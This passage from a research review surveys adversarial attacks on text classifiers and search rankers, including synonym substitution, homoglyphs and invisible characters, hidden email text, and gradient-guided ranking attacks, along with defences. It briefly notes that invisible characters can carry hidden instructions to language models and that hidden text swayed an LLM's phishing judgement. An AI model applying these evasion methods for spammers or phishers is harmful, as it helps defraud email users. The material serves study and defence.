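
where ‖v‖ is the size of the change. A smaller K means that the same edit can move the score less. For a linear function with weights w, K is at most ‖w‖, the overall size of the weights. With weights of 3 and 4, for instance, ‖w‖ is 5, so an edit of size 0.1 can change the score by at most 0.5.

Training with a stronger penalty on large weights makes ‖w‖ smaller. Goren and colleagues concluded that it should also make rankings steadier, and conjectured that any ranking function that varies less with its training data would produce steadier rankings too. Lowd and Meek had similarly found that a stronger penalty made the good word attack harder against spam filters.

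The bound alone doesn't establish this. Halving every weight halves K, but it also halves the gaps between documents' scores, so the same edits still reorder them. A stronger penalty can help only by changing the weights' relative sizes, and whether it does so has to be tested experimentally.

Goren and colleagues tested it by ranking the students' documents again with two kinds of function. One was RankSVM, a linear function trained on pairs of documents, and the other was LambdaMART. For both, stronger limits on the model's complexity went with steadier rankings. The two also differed from each other:

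| Change from one round to the next | LambdaMART | RankSVM |
|---|---|---|
| Top document changed | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| Pairs of documents that swapped order | 34.3% | 26.4% |

RankSVM's rankings were no less accurate. But the students had been editing their documents to rank higher under a version of LambdaMART, so LambdaMART may look less stable in this comparison than it otherwise would.

A ranking can also be too stable, since one that never changed would ignore genuine improvements. On a large web collection, RankSVM became less accurate when the penalty was very strong.

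### Language models as authors

Competitions among students are slow to organise, and researchers have to repeat them to test a new ranking function. Language models can take the students' place. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025), prompted models competed directly against students, and the models given the best prompts compared well with both the students and an earlier automatic method.

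Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, built a simulator in which every author is a language model. They used small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and gave each player a persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. The prompts contained recent documents and rankings and told the models to stay close to their original text. The researchers then compared games between four copies of Llama 3.1 with an earlier competition between groups of four students, using the same ranking function:

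| Measure | Students | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 7 | 30 |
| Distinct documents out of four, by round seven | 3.8 | 3.6 to 3.75 |
| Quality of the top document, out of 3 | 2.05 to 2.15 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Best player's wins, relative to an equal share | 2.62 | 1.4 |

The quality score is the number of annotators, out of three, who judged a document valid rather than keyword-stuffed or spam. The models wrote cleaner text than the students, but their top documents were slightly less relevant. The models also imitated winners, and their documents were more alike than the students' were. The two groups differed slightly in outright copying after seven rounds.

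The last row suggests that the students' games often had a dominant player and the models' games did not. If every round were a lottery among four players, the top player would still average about 1.8 times an equal share of the wins over seven rounds and about 1.4 times over 30. So the students' results reflect real differences between them, while the models' wins look close to random. Near-random wins are expected from four copies of the same model that differ only in persona, and the shared model may also explain part of the similarity between their documents.

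In games with five players, the choice of model mattered most. With Google's Gemma 2, only about half the documents in a round were eventually distinct. Telling Llama not to copy kept more documents distinct but lowered their quality and relevance in most rounds. Switching between BM25 and two neural ranking functions made little difference. Quality tended to decline slightly over the 30 rounds. Mordo and colleagues left games that mix models, or models and people, for later work, so their results may overstate how alike pages would become on a web with many kinds of author.

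*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) notes that researchers have seen imitation among people, among models, and in competitions that mix the two. It also cites evidence that rankers built on language models favour text written by language models, which gives human authors a reason to let a model write for them.

Authors can also train a model to compete instead of only prompting it. In *RLRF* (2025), a model writes several versions of a document and a ranking function ranks them. Training then teaches the model to prefer the highest-ranked version to the lowest, which improves its results in later competitions. In one variant, the training examples come from repeated games between copies of the model. The method needs only the documents' order, not their scores.

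Search engines can discourage authors from copying the top page by rewarding variety in the results, so that a copy gains little. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) models authors competing under such rankings and evaluates ranking functions on diversity and stability. These aims can conflict because rewarding variety makes a page's rank depend partly on what its rivals contain, so one author's edit can give all the others a reason to rewrite.

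## Word substitution against neural text classifiers (2016–2024)

Authors in a ranking competition have to compare whole documents to guess which words help, but an attacker who can query a classifier can test words one at a time. Lowd and Meek's good word attack tested linear filters this way, and the words it found worked in any message because each had a fixed weight. For example, the cheap-mortgage filter in Vakanski's *AML in Cybersecurity* (2023), which credits the example to Lowd, always adds 1.5 for "mortgage". Researchers who began to attack neural classifiers around 2016 could not rely on fixed weights.

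A neural classifier turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. It then combines the embeddings in several layers, so a word's effect on the score depends on the words around it.

The usual attack on image classifiers, which changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, also doesn't work on text. Text is discrete, so readers can see even a one-letter change, such as "film" to "films". *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) gives this as a reason why text is harder to attack unnoticed. Most researchers therefore tried to preserve the meaning of the text by replacing words with synonyms.

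### The procedure on a toy classifier

Suppose a tiny classifier scores each word for reward and urgency. It adds up each set of scores, multiplies the two totals, and labels the message spam if the product exceeds 4. "Claim your free prize today" has a reward total of 3 and an urgency total of 2, so the product is 6.

The attack first ranks the words by how much the score drops when each one is missing:

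importance of word i = score(message) − score(message without word i).

| Word | Reward | Urgency | Score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| your | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| free | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| prize | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| today | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Deleting "claim" would get the message through but spoil the sentence, so the attack looks for a synonym. Suppose a thesaurus offers "allegation", "demand" and "collect". A part-of-speech check removes "allegation", a noun, and a check on the sentence's meaning removes "demand". "Collect" has an urgency of 1.0, which lowers the score to 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The message is still classified as spam, so the attack keeps "collect" and moves on to "prize". "Reward", at 1.8, would leave the score at 4.2, but "award", at 1.5, lowers it to 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75. The classifier now accepts "Collect your free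 award today", so the search stops.

Replacing "prize" with "award" would have lowered the original score by 1.0, but it lowered the score by only 0.75 once "collect" was in place. The same replacement would not change the score of a message with no urgent words. The search is greedy, so it chooses one replacement at a time and never revisits it, which means it can miss a better combination.

### HotFlip, TextFooler and BERT-Attack

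An attacker who knows the model's internals does not have to try every swap. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent the word at position i as a list xᵢ with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, 1 for the word that is there and 0 for all others. The gradient gives the rate at which the model's loss J, its error on the correct label, would change with each entry. Swapping word a for word b turns one entry off and another on, so

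change in loss ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a).

One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap at every position. For the toy classifier, the same calculation on the score predicts a drop of 1.5 for "collect" and 1.0 for "award", or 2.5 for both. The true drop for both is 2.25, because each swap reduces the other's effect. HotFlip handles this by recomputing the gradient after each change, and it keeps several promising sequences of changes instead of one.

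Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly to change single characters. When they used it to replace whole words in film reviews, they required each new word to have the same part of speech as the original and a similar embedding. They found only 41 successful examples with one or two changes, 2% of the sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a scathing review made the classifier label it positive.

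TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, uses only the target's labels and confidence scores, not its gradients. It ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, as in the toy example. If a deletion changes the label, the word's importance also includes the rise in the new label's score. TextFooler finds synonyms using embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. If several replacements change the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original. If none does, it picks the one that lowers the model's confidence most.

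TextFooler lists synonyms for a word without considering the sentence around it, so it can replace a word that has several senses with a synonym for the wrong one. Jin and colleagues report that "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, tried to fix this by using a language model to generate the replacements. BERT, which Google released in 2018, was trained to predict hidden words from their context. BERT-Attack first hides each word in turn to measure how much the target's score depends on it. It then runs the whole sentence through its own copy of BERT to find words that would fit at the chosen position. The original word stays visible in this second step because, given only "I like the" and a gap, BERT could as easily suggest "dog" as "cat". But BERT does not separate synonyms from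 antonyms, so for reviews Li and colleagues filtered out the antonyms with a dictionary.

### The film review benchmark

The standard test used reviews from the film site IMDB, which a classifier had to label positive or negative. The target was a version of BERT trained for this task, then among the best text classifiers available. Li and colleagues compared three attacks:

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per review |
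|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (2018) | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

Without an attack, BERT labelled 90.9% of the reviews correctly. The reviews averaged 215 words, of which TextFooler changed roughly 13 and BERT-Attack nine or ten. The genetic attack, which repeatedly combines the best altered texts found so far, was tested on only 50 reviews, while the others were tested on 1,000. Older neural networks did even worse than BERT under attack, and TextFooler reduced the accuracy of one from 89.2% to zero.

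Ranking the words matters a great deal. On a set of shorter reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy was still 68.3%.

The attacker in these tests receives an exact confidence score after every query, which a spammer rarely gets from a mail provider. A spammer could avoid the queries by training a surrogate model, but Jin and colleagues found that altered reviews transferred poorly between models. Two other networks correctly labelled 84% and 85% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT.

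### Tests on spam

Hotoğlu and colleagues trained six neural filters and attacked them with synonym substitution and other methods. One test used the Enron collection, which combines legitimate mail from the company's employees with spam from other sources. To choose which words to replace, the researchers fed each word by itself to a filter built on an LSTM, a network that reads text in order, and recorded its spam probability. This takes one query per word, and the resulting list can be reused for every message. They then replaced spam-like words in spam and innocent-looking words in legitimate mail.

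The LSTM filter's accuracy fell from 98.56% to 96.34%, and that of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fell from 97.31% to 93.82%. These drops are small compared with the IMDB results, but the attack was much weaker. It replaced a fixed share of words instead of searching until the label changed, and many of the chosen words had no synonym. Deleting the chosen words instead cut the LSTM filter's accuracy to 65.35%, so the filter depended on them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well the filters would resist TextFooler.

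Other researchers have altered the filter's features first and then turned the result back into words. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, describe a method Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021. It starts with a support vector machine that represents each message by the TF-IDF values of its words. It then changes a spam message's values in small steps to make the message look legitimate, staying within a fixed distance of the original, until the label changes.

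The result is a list of numbers that may not match any message. To get back to text, the method keeps the words that occur only in legitimate mail and whose values changed most. Their values have risen from zero, and a spammer can imitate that change by adding the words to a message. The method is therefore a good word attack with a new way of finding the words. Tang and Li report that it worked against the support vector machine, and against decision trees, logistic regression and a simple neural network that the attacker had not seen.

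They then tried the words on filters built from BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For Enron the method produced 11 words, and their effect depended heavily on where in the message they went:

| Position of the added words | Spam missed by GPT-2 filter | Spam missed by BERT filter |
|---|---|---|
| No added words | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Beginning | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 34.5% |
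| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 13.1% |
| End | 5.4% | 2.8% |

Tang and Li attribute this to the way language models use earlier text to interpret what follows. A simpler explanation, probably at least as important, is that their filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a message. Many of the added words were rare names that break into several tokens, so putting them at the beginning could push most of the sales pitch past that limit. A filter that read the whole message might do much better.

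The words were also specific to the collection. "Enrononline" marks a message as legitimate only for people who worked with Enron, much as "Lisp" did for Graham. A spammer would need samples of the recipients' mail to find such words.

### Did the meaning survive?

The most damaging criticism of the film review results came from Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well below the 4 they considered necessary. In one example, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The new wording is no longer praise, so changing the label from positive to negative is hardly an error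 by the classifier.

Jin and colleagues had reported better results from their own judges, who gave the altered short reviews the same label as the originals 92% of the time and rated their similarity at 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues attributed the difference to the question the judges were asked. People may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

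"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" (2020) raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate on IMDB fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. The limit on how far a replacement could be from the original word had the largest effect: without it, the success rate rose to 87.1%. The paper also found that the genetic attack's search outperformed TextFooler's when both had the same constraints. TextFooler had looked stronger because it accepted worse synonyms.

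One reply is that an attack on a classifier only has to preserve the correct label. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people classified altered IMDB reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. That test used a different attack, so it doesn't validate TextFooler's success rates. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), judges compared three methods and found TextFooler's sentences the most natural and most similar to the originals, but another method preserved the sentiment better. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) gives the example of replacing "destroy" with "save", which reads more naturally than replacing it with "knock" but reverses the meaning.

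The loss of meaning matters less for spam than for film reviews, as long as the payload remains intact. A message that offers an "award" instead of a "prize" is still spam, and the spammer can profit from it.

### Do spammers need to be subtle?

In 2022, Chen and colleagues questioned why adversarial changes should be imperceptible. The recipient of a spam message has no original to compare it with. The researchers built a benchmark, Advbench, around tasks where someone has a motive to attack. According to *Q-FAKER* (2025), it covers spam, disinformation, toxic language and sensitive information.

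*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) had already urged security researchers to start from what attackers do to real systems, and gave spammers who misspell words as an example. If crude misspellings get through, a spammer has no reason to send hundreds of queries per message. The paper also records a partial defence by co-author Ian Goodfellow, who considers the study of very small changes useful basic research that may matter for security later.

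Synonyms also have a practical advantage over misspellings. A filter can learn an odd spelling, such as Graham's "V1agra", and then use it as strong evidence of spam, but learning to block "award" would produce more false positives because the word is common in legitimate mail. Readers may also notice crude changes. Tang and Li point out that a string of unrelated words at the top of an email is likely to put the recipient off. Subtlety is therefore useful to some spammers, perhaps those who write to a few valuable targets, but this isn't evidence that many of them use these algorithms.

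### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data, as Lowd and Meek did when they retrained their filters on attacked spam. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it on a classifier that reads news stories character by character, creating new altered examples throughout training. HotFlip's success rate against the classifier fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, and the classifier's error on unaltered stories fell from 8.27% to 7.65%. To save time, they trained the classifier against a faster but weaker version of HotFlip than the one they tested it with.

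The results for synonyms are less encouraging. Jin and colleagues added successful TextFooler examples to BERT's training data, and its accuracy under a new attack on short film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues did the same with 7,382 TextFooler examples and, averaging five training runs, found no significant gain in robustness and a slight drop in accuracy on unaltered reviews. Training on the 825 examples that passed their stricter checks did not reduce accuracy, but it didn't improve robustness either.

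### Proving that no synonym will work

Adversarial training protects, at best, against the attacks the defender thought to run. Certified robustness is a proof that no combination of allowed synonyms can change the label of a particular text. A long text has too many combinations to check individually, so *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each value in the network across all allowed substitutions.

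In the toy example, suppose the allowed swaps are "collect" for "claim", and "award" or "reward" for "prize". The reward total must then lie between 2.5 and 3, the urgency total between 1.5 and 2, and the score between 3.75 and 6. With a threshold of 3.5, these bounds would prove that all six versions of the message would be classified as spam, without testing any of them. With the actual threshold of 4, no such proof is possible, because the attack succeeded.

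The bounds can also be too loose. If one substitute has a reward of 0 and an urgency of 2, and another has a reward of 2 and an urgency of 0, the calculation must also cover a word with 0 for both, even if no such word exists. These errors build up from layer to layer. Training the network to keep its worst-case loss low makes the bounds much tighter, and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) reports accuracy on unaltered text comparable to that of ordinary training. But those networks were fairly shallow. When *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applied interval bounds to BERT, the bounds were too loose to certify anything.

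Other methods can certify larger models, though sometimes with a large loss of accuracy. SAFER classifies many randomly reworded copies of a text and takes the majority label. In the 2022 comparison, its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% as the researchers made it more robust. Their own method did better, with certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp reviews. For nearly a quarter of the IMDB reviews, the model either misclassified the original text or gave an answer that could not be proven to hold under word substitution.

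Such a certificate would protect a spam filter less than these percentages suggest, because the proof covers only replacing words with synonyms on the defender's list. A spammer can also add a sentence, misspell a word or rewrite the whole message.

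## Look-alike characters and hidden text (2019–2026)

Replacing "prize" with "award" changes what the recipient reads, but a spammer can also change the text the filter receives without changing how the message looks. Computers store text as numbers, and characters with different numbers can look the same on a screen. In Unicode, the standard behind almost all web text, the Latin "a" is number 97 and the Cyrillic "а" used in Russian is number 1072, but the two look alike in most fonts.

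In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) sort such changes into four families. Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room, so a sender can put them anywhere in a word. Homoglyphs are look-alikes such as the two versions of "a". Reorderings store the letters in a different order and add control characters, meant for right-to-left languages, that make the screen show the letters in the usual order. Deletions add a letter followed by a control character that erases it. Most browsers show traces of deletions, so attackers would probably avoid them.

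Phishers used some of these tricks before researchers tested them on search engines. Boucher and colleagues cite a 2019 report of invisible characters in phishing emails aimed at Microsoft Office 365 users.

### One word through a tokeniser

A neural filter's tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up an embedding for each token instead of processing the letters directly.

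Suppose the vocabulary contains "funding", "fun" and "ding", and the tokeniser always takes the longest entry that matches the next characters. It turns "funding" into a single token, which appeared often in the loan scams in the model's training data. If the sender puts an invisible character after "fun", the tokeniser splits the word into "fun", an "unknown" token for the invisible character, and "ding". The recipient still sees "funding", but the model gets three embeddings that have little to do with borrowing money. Some tokenisers remove invisible characters first, so the trick doesn't work on them.

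Homoglyphs also produce rare or unknown tokens. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested them on a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Replacing 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, let 13% of the texts evade the detector. Replacing 20% let 41% evade it, and replacing more did not change the rate. The rate may have levelled off because unknown tokens remove evidence for one label without supplying any for the other. A spam filter could behave differently.

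The altered characters also have to survive delivery. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), Salman, Islam and colleagues sent ten text messages with each kind of alteration to an Android phone and an iPhone. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact on both. Reordering failed because the sender's messaging app corrupted the control character it relies on.

### Hiding and surfacing pages in search engines

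In web search, both the page and the query can contain altered text. Boucher and colleagues describe an attack in which someone promoting an unproven drug builds several websites praising it and alters the drug's name in the same invisible way on each. The promoter then posts the altered name on social media. A reader who copies it into a search engine finds only the promoter's sites, because no others contain that exact sequence of characters. Typing the name instead returns the normal results.

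To test this, the researchers used Simple Wikipedia, an English edition with about 224,000 short articles. They picked 100 articles and put eight versions of each on their own site, one unaltered and seven with different changes. They asked Google and Bing to index the site. Google still hadn't indexed some of the pages after a year, and Bing indexed fewer than Google. The researchers also indexed every version of the whole encyclopedia in Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine.

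They measured two effects:

- **Hiding:** they searched for an article's normal title among pages with one type of change. The attack succeeded if the article was missing from the first page of results.
- **Surfacing:** they searched the whole site for the altered title. The attack succeeded if the article with the same alteration appeared on the first page.

The table shows how much more often altered pages stayed hidden than unaltered ones, in percentage points:

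| Change | Google | Bing | Elasticsearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1 | 98 | 99 |
| Zero-width joiner | 2 | 98 | 99 |
| Homoglyphs | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Reordering | 100 | 77 | 99 |
| Deletion (two kinds) | 96 to 100 | 58 to 69 | 99 |

Google evidently ignored two of the invisible characters, and Bing seemed to have no defence against any of the changes.

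The surfacing results were more mixed. On Google, pages with homoglyphs or reordering surfaced 58 to 59 points more often than unaltered pages. The gap is partly an artefact, because Google could read two of the altered versions and seemed to treat them and the unaltered page as duplicates, showing only one of the three. On Bing, altered pages surfaced less often than unaltered ones for every change except reordering, though the samples were small. On Elasticsearch, every change worked except the zero-width space.

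The researchers also ran 100 altered questions as whole-web searches on Google and Bing. With nine changes per question, reordering replaced almost all the usual results on both engines. The zero-width joiner replaced 2% of them on Google and 86% on Bing. Homoglyphs and reordering also made Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard cite almost entirely different sources. These tests show that altered queries disrupt search, but not that an attacker's page would rank first.

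The technique is nearly useless for ordinary SEO because a page written in altered characters does not appear in results for normally typed searches. It suits someone who can get people to copy a particular phrase into a search engine, or who has to publish a document but would prefer that nobody find it. Boucher and colleagues give court disclosures and patents as examples of the second use.

As defences, they proposed that search engines warn users when a query contains suspicious characters, or normalise pages and queries by removing invisible characters, resolving control characters and replacing homoglyphs with common letters. They informed the operators of both commercial engines before publishing. The results date from 2023 or earlier, and either company may have changed how it handles these characters since then.

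### RETVec

A filter can also use an encoder that tolerates altered spelling. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues designed one at Google, *RETVec* (2023), which has no vocabulary and therefore no unknown tokens.

RETVec takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits, or bits, for a total of 16 × 24 = 384 bits per word. The Latin "a" is number 97 and the Cyrillic "а" is number 1072. These numbers differ in four bits, so swapping one letter for the other changes only four of the 384. Inserting a character disrupts the encoding more, because it moves every later letter to a new position.

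A small neural network then compresses the 384 bits into an embedding of 256 numbers. The researchers trained it on words from 157 languages, plus random strings, and made versions of each with up to four typing errors. Training moved the embeddings of versions of the same word closer together and pushed those of different words apart. "Funding" and "fundnig" should therefore have similar embeddings, even if the filter has never seen the second spelling.

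Bursztein and colleagues trained the same small BERT model to sort news stories by topic, changing only the encoder, and attacked each version with three published methods that alter characters:

| Encoder | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece (common tokeniser) | 89.8% | 25.8% | 71.3% |
| BPE (common tokeniser) | 90.8% | 29.2% | 67.8% |
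| fastText (word embeddings) | 92.6% | 40.5% | 56.3% |
| RETVec, bits only | 93.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% |
| RETVec, bits and trained network | 93.7% | 51.7% | 44.8% |

The last two rows are almost the same, so most of the resistance to these attacks came from the binary encoding, though the attacks still worked nearly half the time. The trained network made more difference against random typing errors, where it raised accuracy by up to 15%. Missing letters remained the hardest errors for RETVec.

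In November 2023 Google announced that Gmail's spam classifier was using RETVec. It said the change had improved the spam detection rate by 38%, reduced the false positive rate by 19.4% and cut the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%.

Bursztein and colleagues describe a test on Google's internal data in which RETVec caught 38% of the spam that the old version missed. The 38% cannot be an increase in total spam caught if the old filter already caught more than about 72%, because the new total would exceed 100%. At a false positive rate of 0.80%, the share of spam caught rose by about 0.51 percentage points. If both figures describe the same test, the old model missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. That is a large improvement for a mature filter, but much smaller than a 38% increase in total spam caught. The paper held the false positive rate fixed, so the 19.4% reduction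 in false positives must come from a separate comparison.

### Hidden text in emails

Most commercial email uses HTML, the markup language of web pages, so a sender can include text and hide it from the recipient. Email spammers mostly hide innocent text, rather than the keywords that web spammers hid. Security companies call this trick "hidden text salting".

Much hidden text is a good word attack that the recipient can't see, so spammers can add whole paragraphs of normal prose without putting readers off.

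*Too salty to handle*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, describes hidden text that the group found in emails between March 2024 and July 2025. One scam email that imitated PayPal contained a hidden sentence about an order. Another email, whose visible text was in English, contained hidden French words that confused Microsoft's language detection and so might have avoided filters meant for English. Other senders broke up brand names with random hidden characters. Talos also found that a little hidden text could change how GPT-4o mini, a small language model, classified the purpose of a phishing email, though it gave only two examples.

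In January 2025 Cisco Talos noted an increase in the use of hidden text. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) counted more than a million phishing attacks that used it between April and July 2026. Both companies sell email security. Barracuda's count of detected attacks doesn't show what share of all phishing used hidden text or how often it worked.

A French study gives a better idea of the share. Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, inspected 386 phishing emails that people had reported in 2024:

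| Technique | Share of emails |
|---|---|
| Main text in an image | 47.0% |
| Hidden meaningful text, such as news or Wikipedia passages | 15.3% |
| Long hidden random strings | 15.1% |
| Words split by markup | 4.2% |
| Homoglyphs | 0.3% (one email) |

Homoglyphs, which researchers have studied in detail, were very rare in this sample. The sample covers one country and includes only emails that recipients reported, so it leaves out those that filters blocked completely.

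Dalmiere and colleagues then ran the emails through SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. They found no statistically significant link between either kind of hidden text and the spam score, and the estimates pointed towards higher scores. Emails that put their text in an image scored slightly lower. The hidden-text result is weak evidence against hidden text as an evasion method, because the researchers tested only one filter and didn't compare the same email with and without the hidden part.

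### The "funding" campaign

The split "funding" in the tokeniser example comes from a real campaign. Microsoft (2026) had set up a search for a rare block of invisible characters because AI researchers had shown that these characters could carry hidden instructions to language models. The search matched about 21,000 emails on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The new messages offered business loans and credit. Their senders had put one invisible character inside words such as "funding", and the messages contained no hidden instructions.

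In the first weeks, the campaign sent between 1 million and 2.37 million messages per weekday and almost none at weekends. Volume fell about 80% by late March and dropped sharply again after 15 May. The wider phishing operation started before the senders adopted these characters and continued after they stopped using them.

TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used*, a news report on the findings, concluded that the evasion had failed. Microsoft says that other layers of its defences flagged more than 99% of the messages without having to detect the characters, though 1% of 2 million messages a day would still be 20,000. Those layers included reputation checks on senders and links as well as text classifiers, so the figure doesn't show whether the trick fooled the classifiers.

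The characters also exposed the campaign, much as "V1agra" had exposed Graham's spammers. Legitimate mail uses them mainly in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which falsely triggered the first version of Microsoft's search. Once Microsoft excluded the flags, the characters became a strong sign of spam.

### What each defence misses

Normalising the text takes little computation and completely undoes the "funding" trick. Running text recognition software on an image of the displayed message is slower but closer to what the recipient sees. RETVec and similar encoders don't need a list of suspicious characters.

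| Defence | Handles | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising characters | Invisible characters and known homoglyphs | Homoglyphs not on its list, ordinary misspellings, hidden paragraphs, text in images |
| Reading the displayed message as an image | Hidden text, invisible characters, most homoglyphs, text in images | Text too distorted to recognise, and any sign that the sender hid something |
| Robust encoder | Many misspellings and look-alikes, including new ones | Hidden paragraphs, text in images, and many deliberate attacks |

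A hidden paragraph gets past the first and third defences because its words are correctly spelled and use ordinary characters. Talos recommends removing hidden text before any classifier reads the message. To do this, the filter has to work out what a mail program would display. Hidden content alone doesn't prove bad intent, because legitimate newsletters often include a second layout for phones and hide whichever one the reader doesn't need.

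Cleaning up a message also removes evidence of evasion, so Microsoft advises mail providers to strip the invisible characters before matching words and to treat their presence as a warning sign. Homoglyphs need more care because a Cyrillic "а" is suspicious in an English word but normal in a Russian one.

These measures are still needed when filters are trained on altered messages. Salman and colleagues found that this training protected text-message filters well against changes similar to those in the training data, but much less against homoglyphs when the training data had none. They got better results by combining models with different tokenisers and blocking a message if any of them labelled it spam. This also blocks more legitimate messages, so they recommend different settings for banking messages and one-time passcodes than for marketing.

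## Attacks on neural ranking models (2020–2026)

Altering characters does little for ordinary SEO, so an author who wants a better rank has to change the words. Since 2020, researchers have adapted synonym attacks from text classifiers to the neural networks that rank search results, and have found that some much cruder methods also work.

### Two stages of search

Running a large neural network on millions of pages for every query would take far too long, so most neural search systems work in two stages (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, 2024). A fast retriever picks a small set of candidates, often 100, and a slower neural ranker orders them.

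The retriever may use BM25, which counts words. Dense retrieval compares vectors instead. Before anyone searches, a network turns each passage in the collection into an embedding. When a query q arrives, the system computes its embedding too and looks for the passages d whose embeddings point in the most similar direction. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖),

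which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A passage about car loans can therefore match the query "borrow money for a vehicle" without sharing a word with it. But each passage gets a single embedding for all queries, so fine detail is lost.

The neural ranker takes the query and a document together as one text, and its layers combine words from both. Processing them together is more accurate, but the system can't do any of the work in advance, so it runs the ranker only on the candidates. In most of the attacks below, the attacker's document is assumed to be a candidate already, and the attacker tries only to raise its ranker score.

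### How PRADA works

*PRADA*, the attack by Wu and colleagues, requires only the order of the target's results. It trains its surrogate s on that order: for each query, the top result counts as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant. Training minimises

max(0, 1 − s(q, top) + s(q, other)).

This loss is zero once the top document scores at least 1 more than the other. If they score 2.0 and 1.5, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the scores further apart.

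The attacker then puts their own document in place of the top one and adds up the loss over all its rivals. The gradient of this total with respect to a word's embedding shows how strongly a small change to that word would affect the document's position. The attacker replaces the words with the largest gradients.

To choose replacements, the attack shifts the embeddings of these words in the direction that lowers the loss. The shifted embeddings rarely match real words, so the attack looks up synonyms for each word and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the shifted one. It submits the changed document to the real ranker, keeps the synonym only if the rank improves, and goes on to the next word.

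Wu and colleagues let PRADA try replacing up to 50 words in a document and 20 in a short passage. Their later work on certified defences instead limited the attacker to replacing a fraction δ of a document's words. With δ = 0.05, the attacker may replace at most 20 words on a 400-word page.

In 2022, the PRADA paper tested its attack on MS MARCO, a public collection built from Bing searches, with 3.2 million documents and a separate set of 8.8 million passages averaging 58 words. The target was a version of BERT trained for ranking. For each of 200 queries, the paper attacked nine documents, one from each block of ten places between 11th and 100th. PRADA raised the rank of 96.7% of the documents while changing 4.0% of their words, and of 91.4% of the passages while changing 7.8%. Keyword stuffing, which simply overwrote words with query terms, raised 93.1% of the documents and 99.5% of the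 passages, but changed about three times as many words.

PRADA's success rate is high in large part because any rise in rank counts as success and the attack can try dozens of changes to produce one. When Wu and colleagues picked the words at random instead of by gradient, 86.1% of the documents still rose. When they shifted the embeddings in random directions, 94.7% did. Without the synonym lists and the check after each replacement, the rate fell to 39.6%. Trial and error against the real ranker therefore seems to matter more than the surrogate model's gradients.

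Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, measured how far the PRADA attack moves a document when limited to changing 25 words. Against a BERT ranker, documents that started between 30th and 60th place rose by 26 places on average, and 69.3% reached the top ten. Documents from the very bottom of the 100 candidates rose by 56 places, but only 9.6% reached the top ten.

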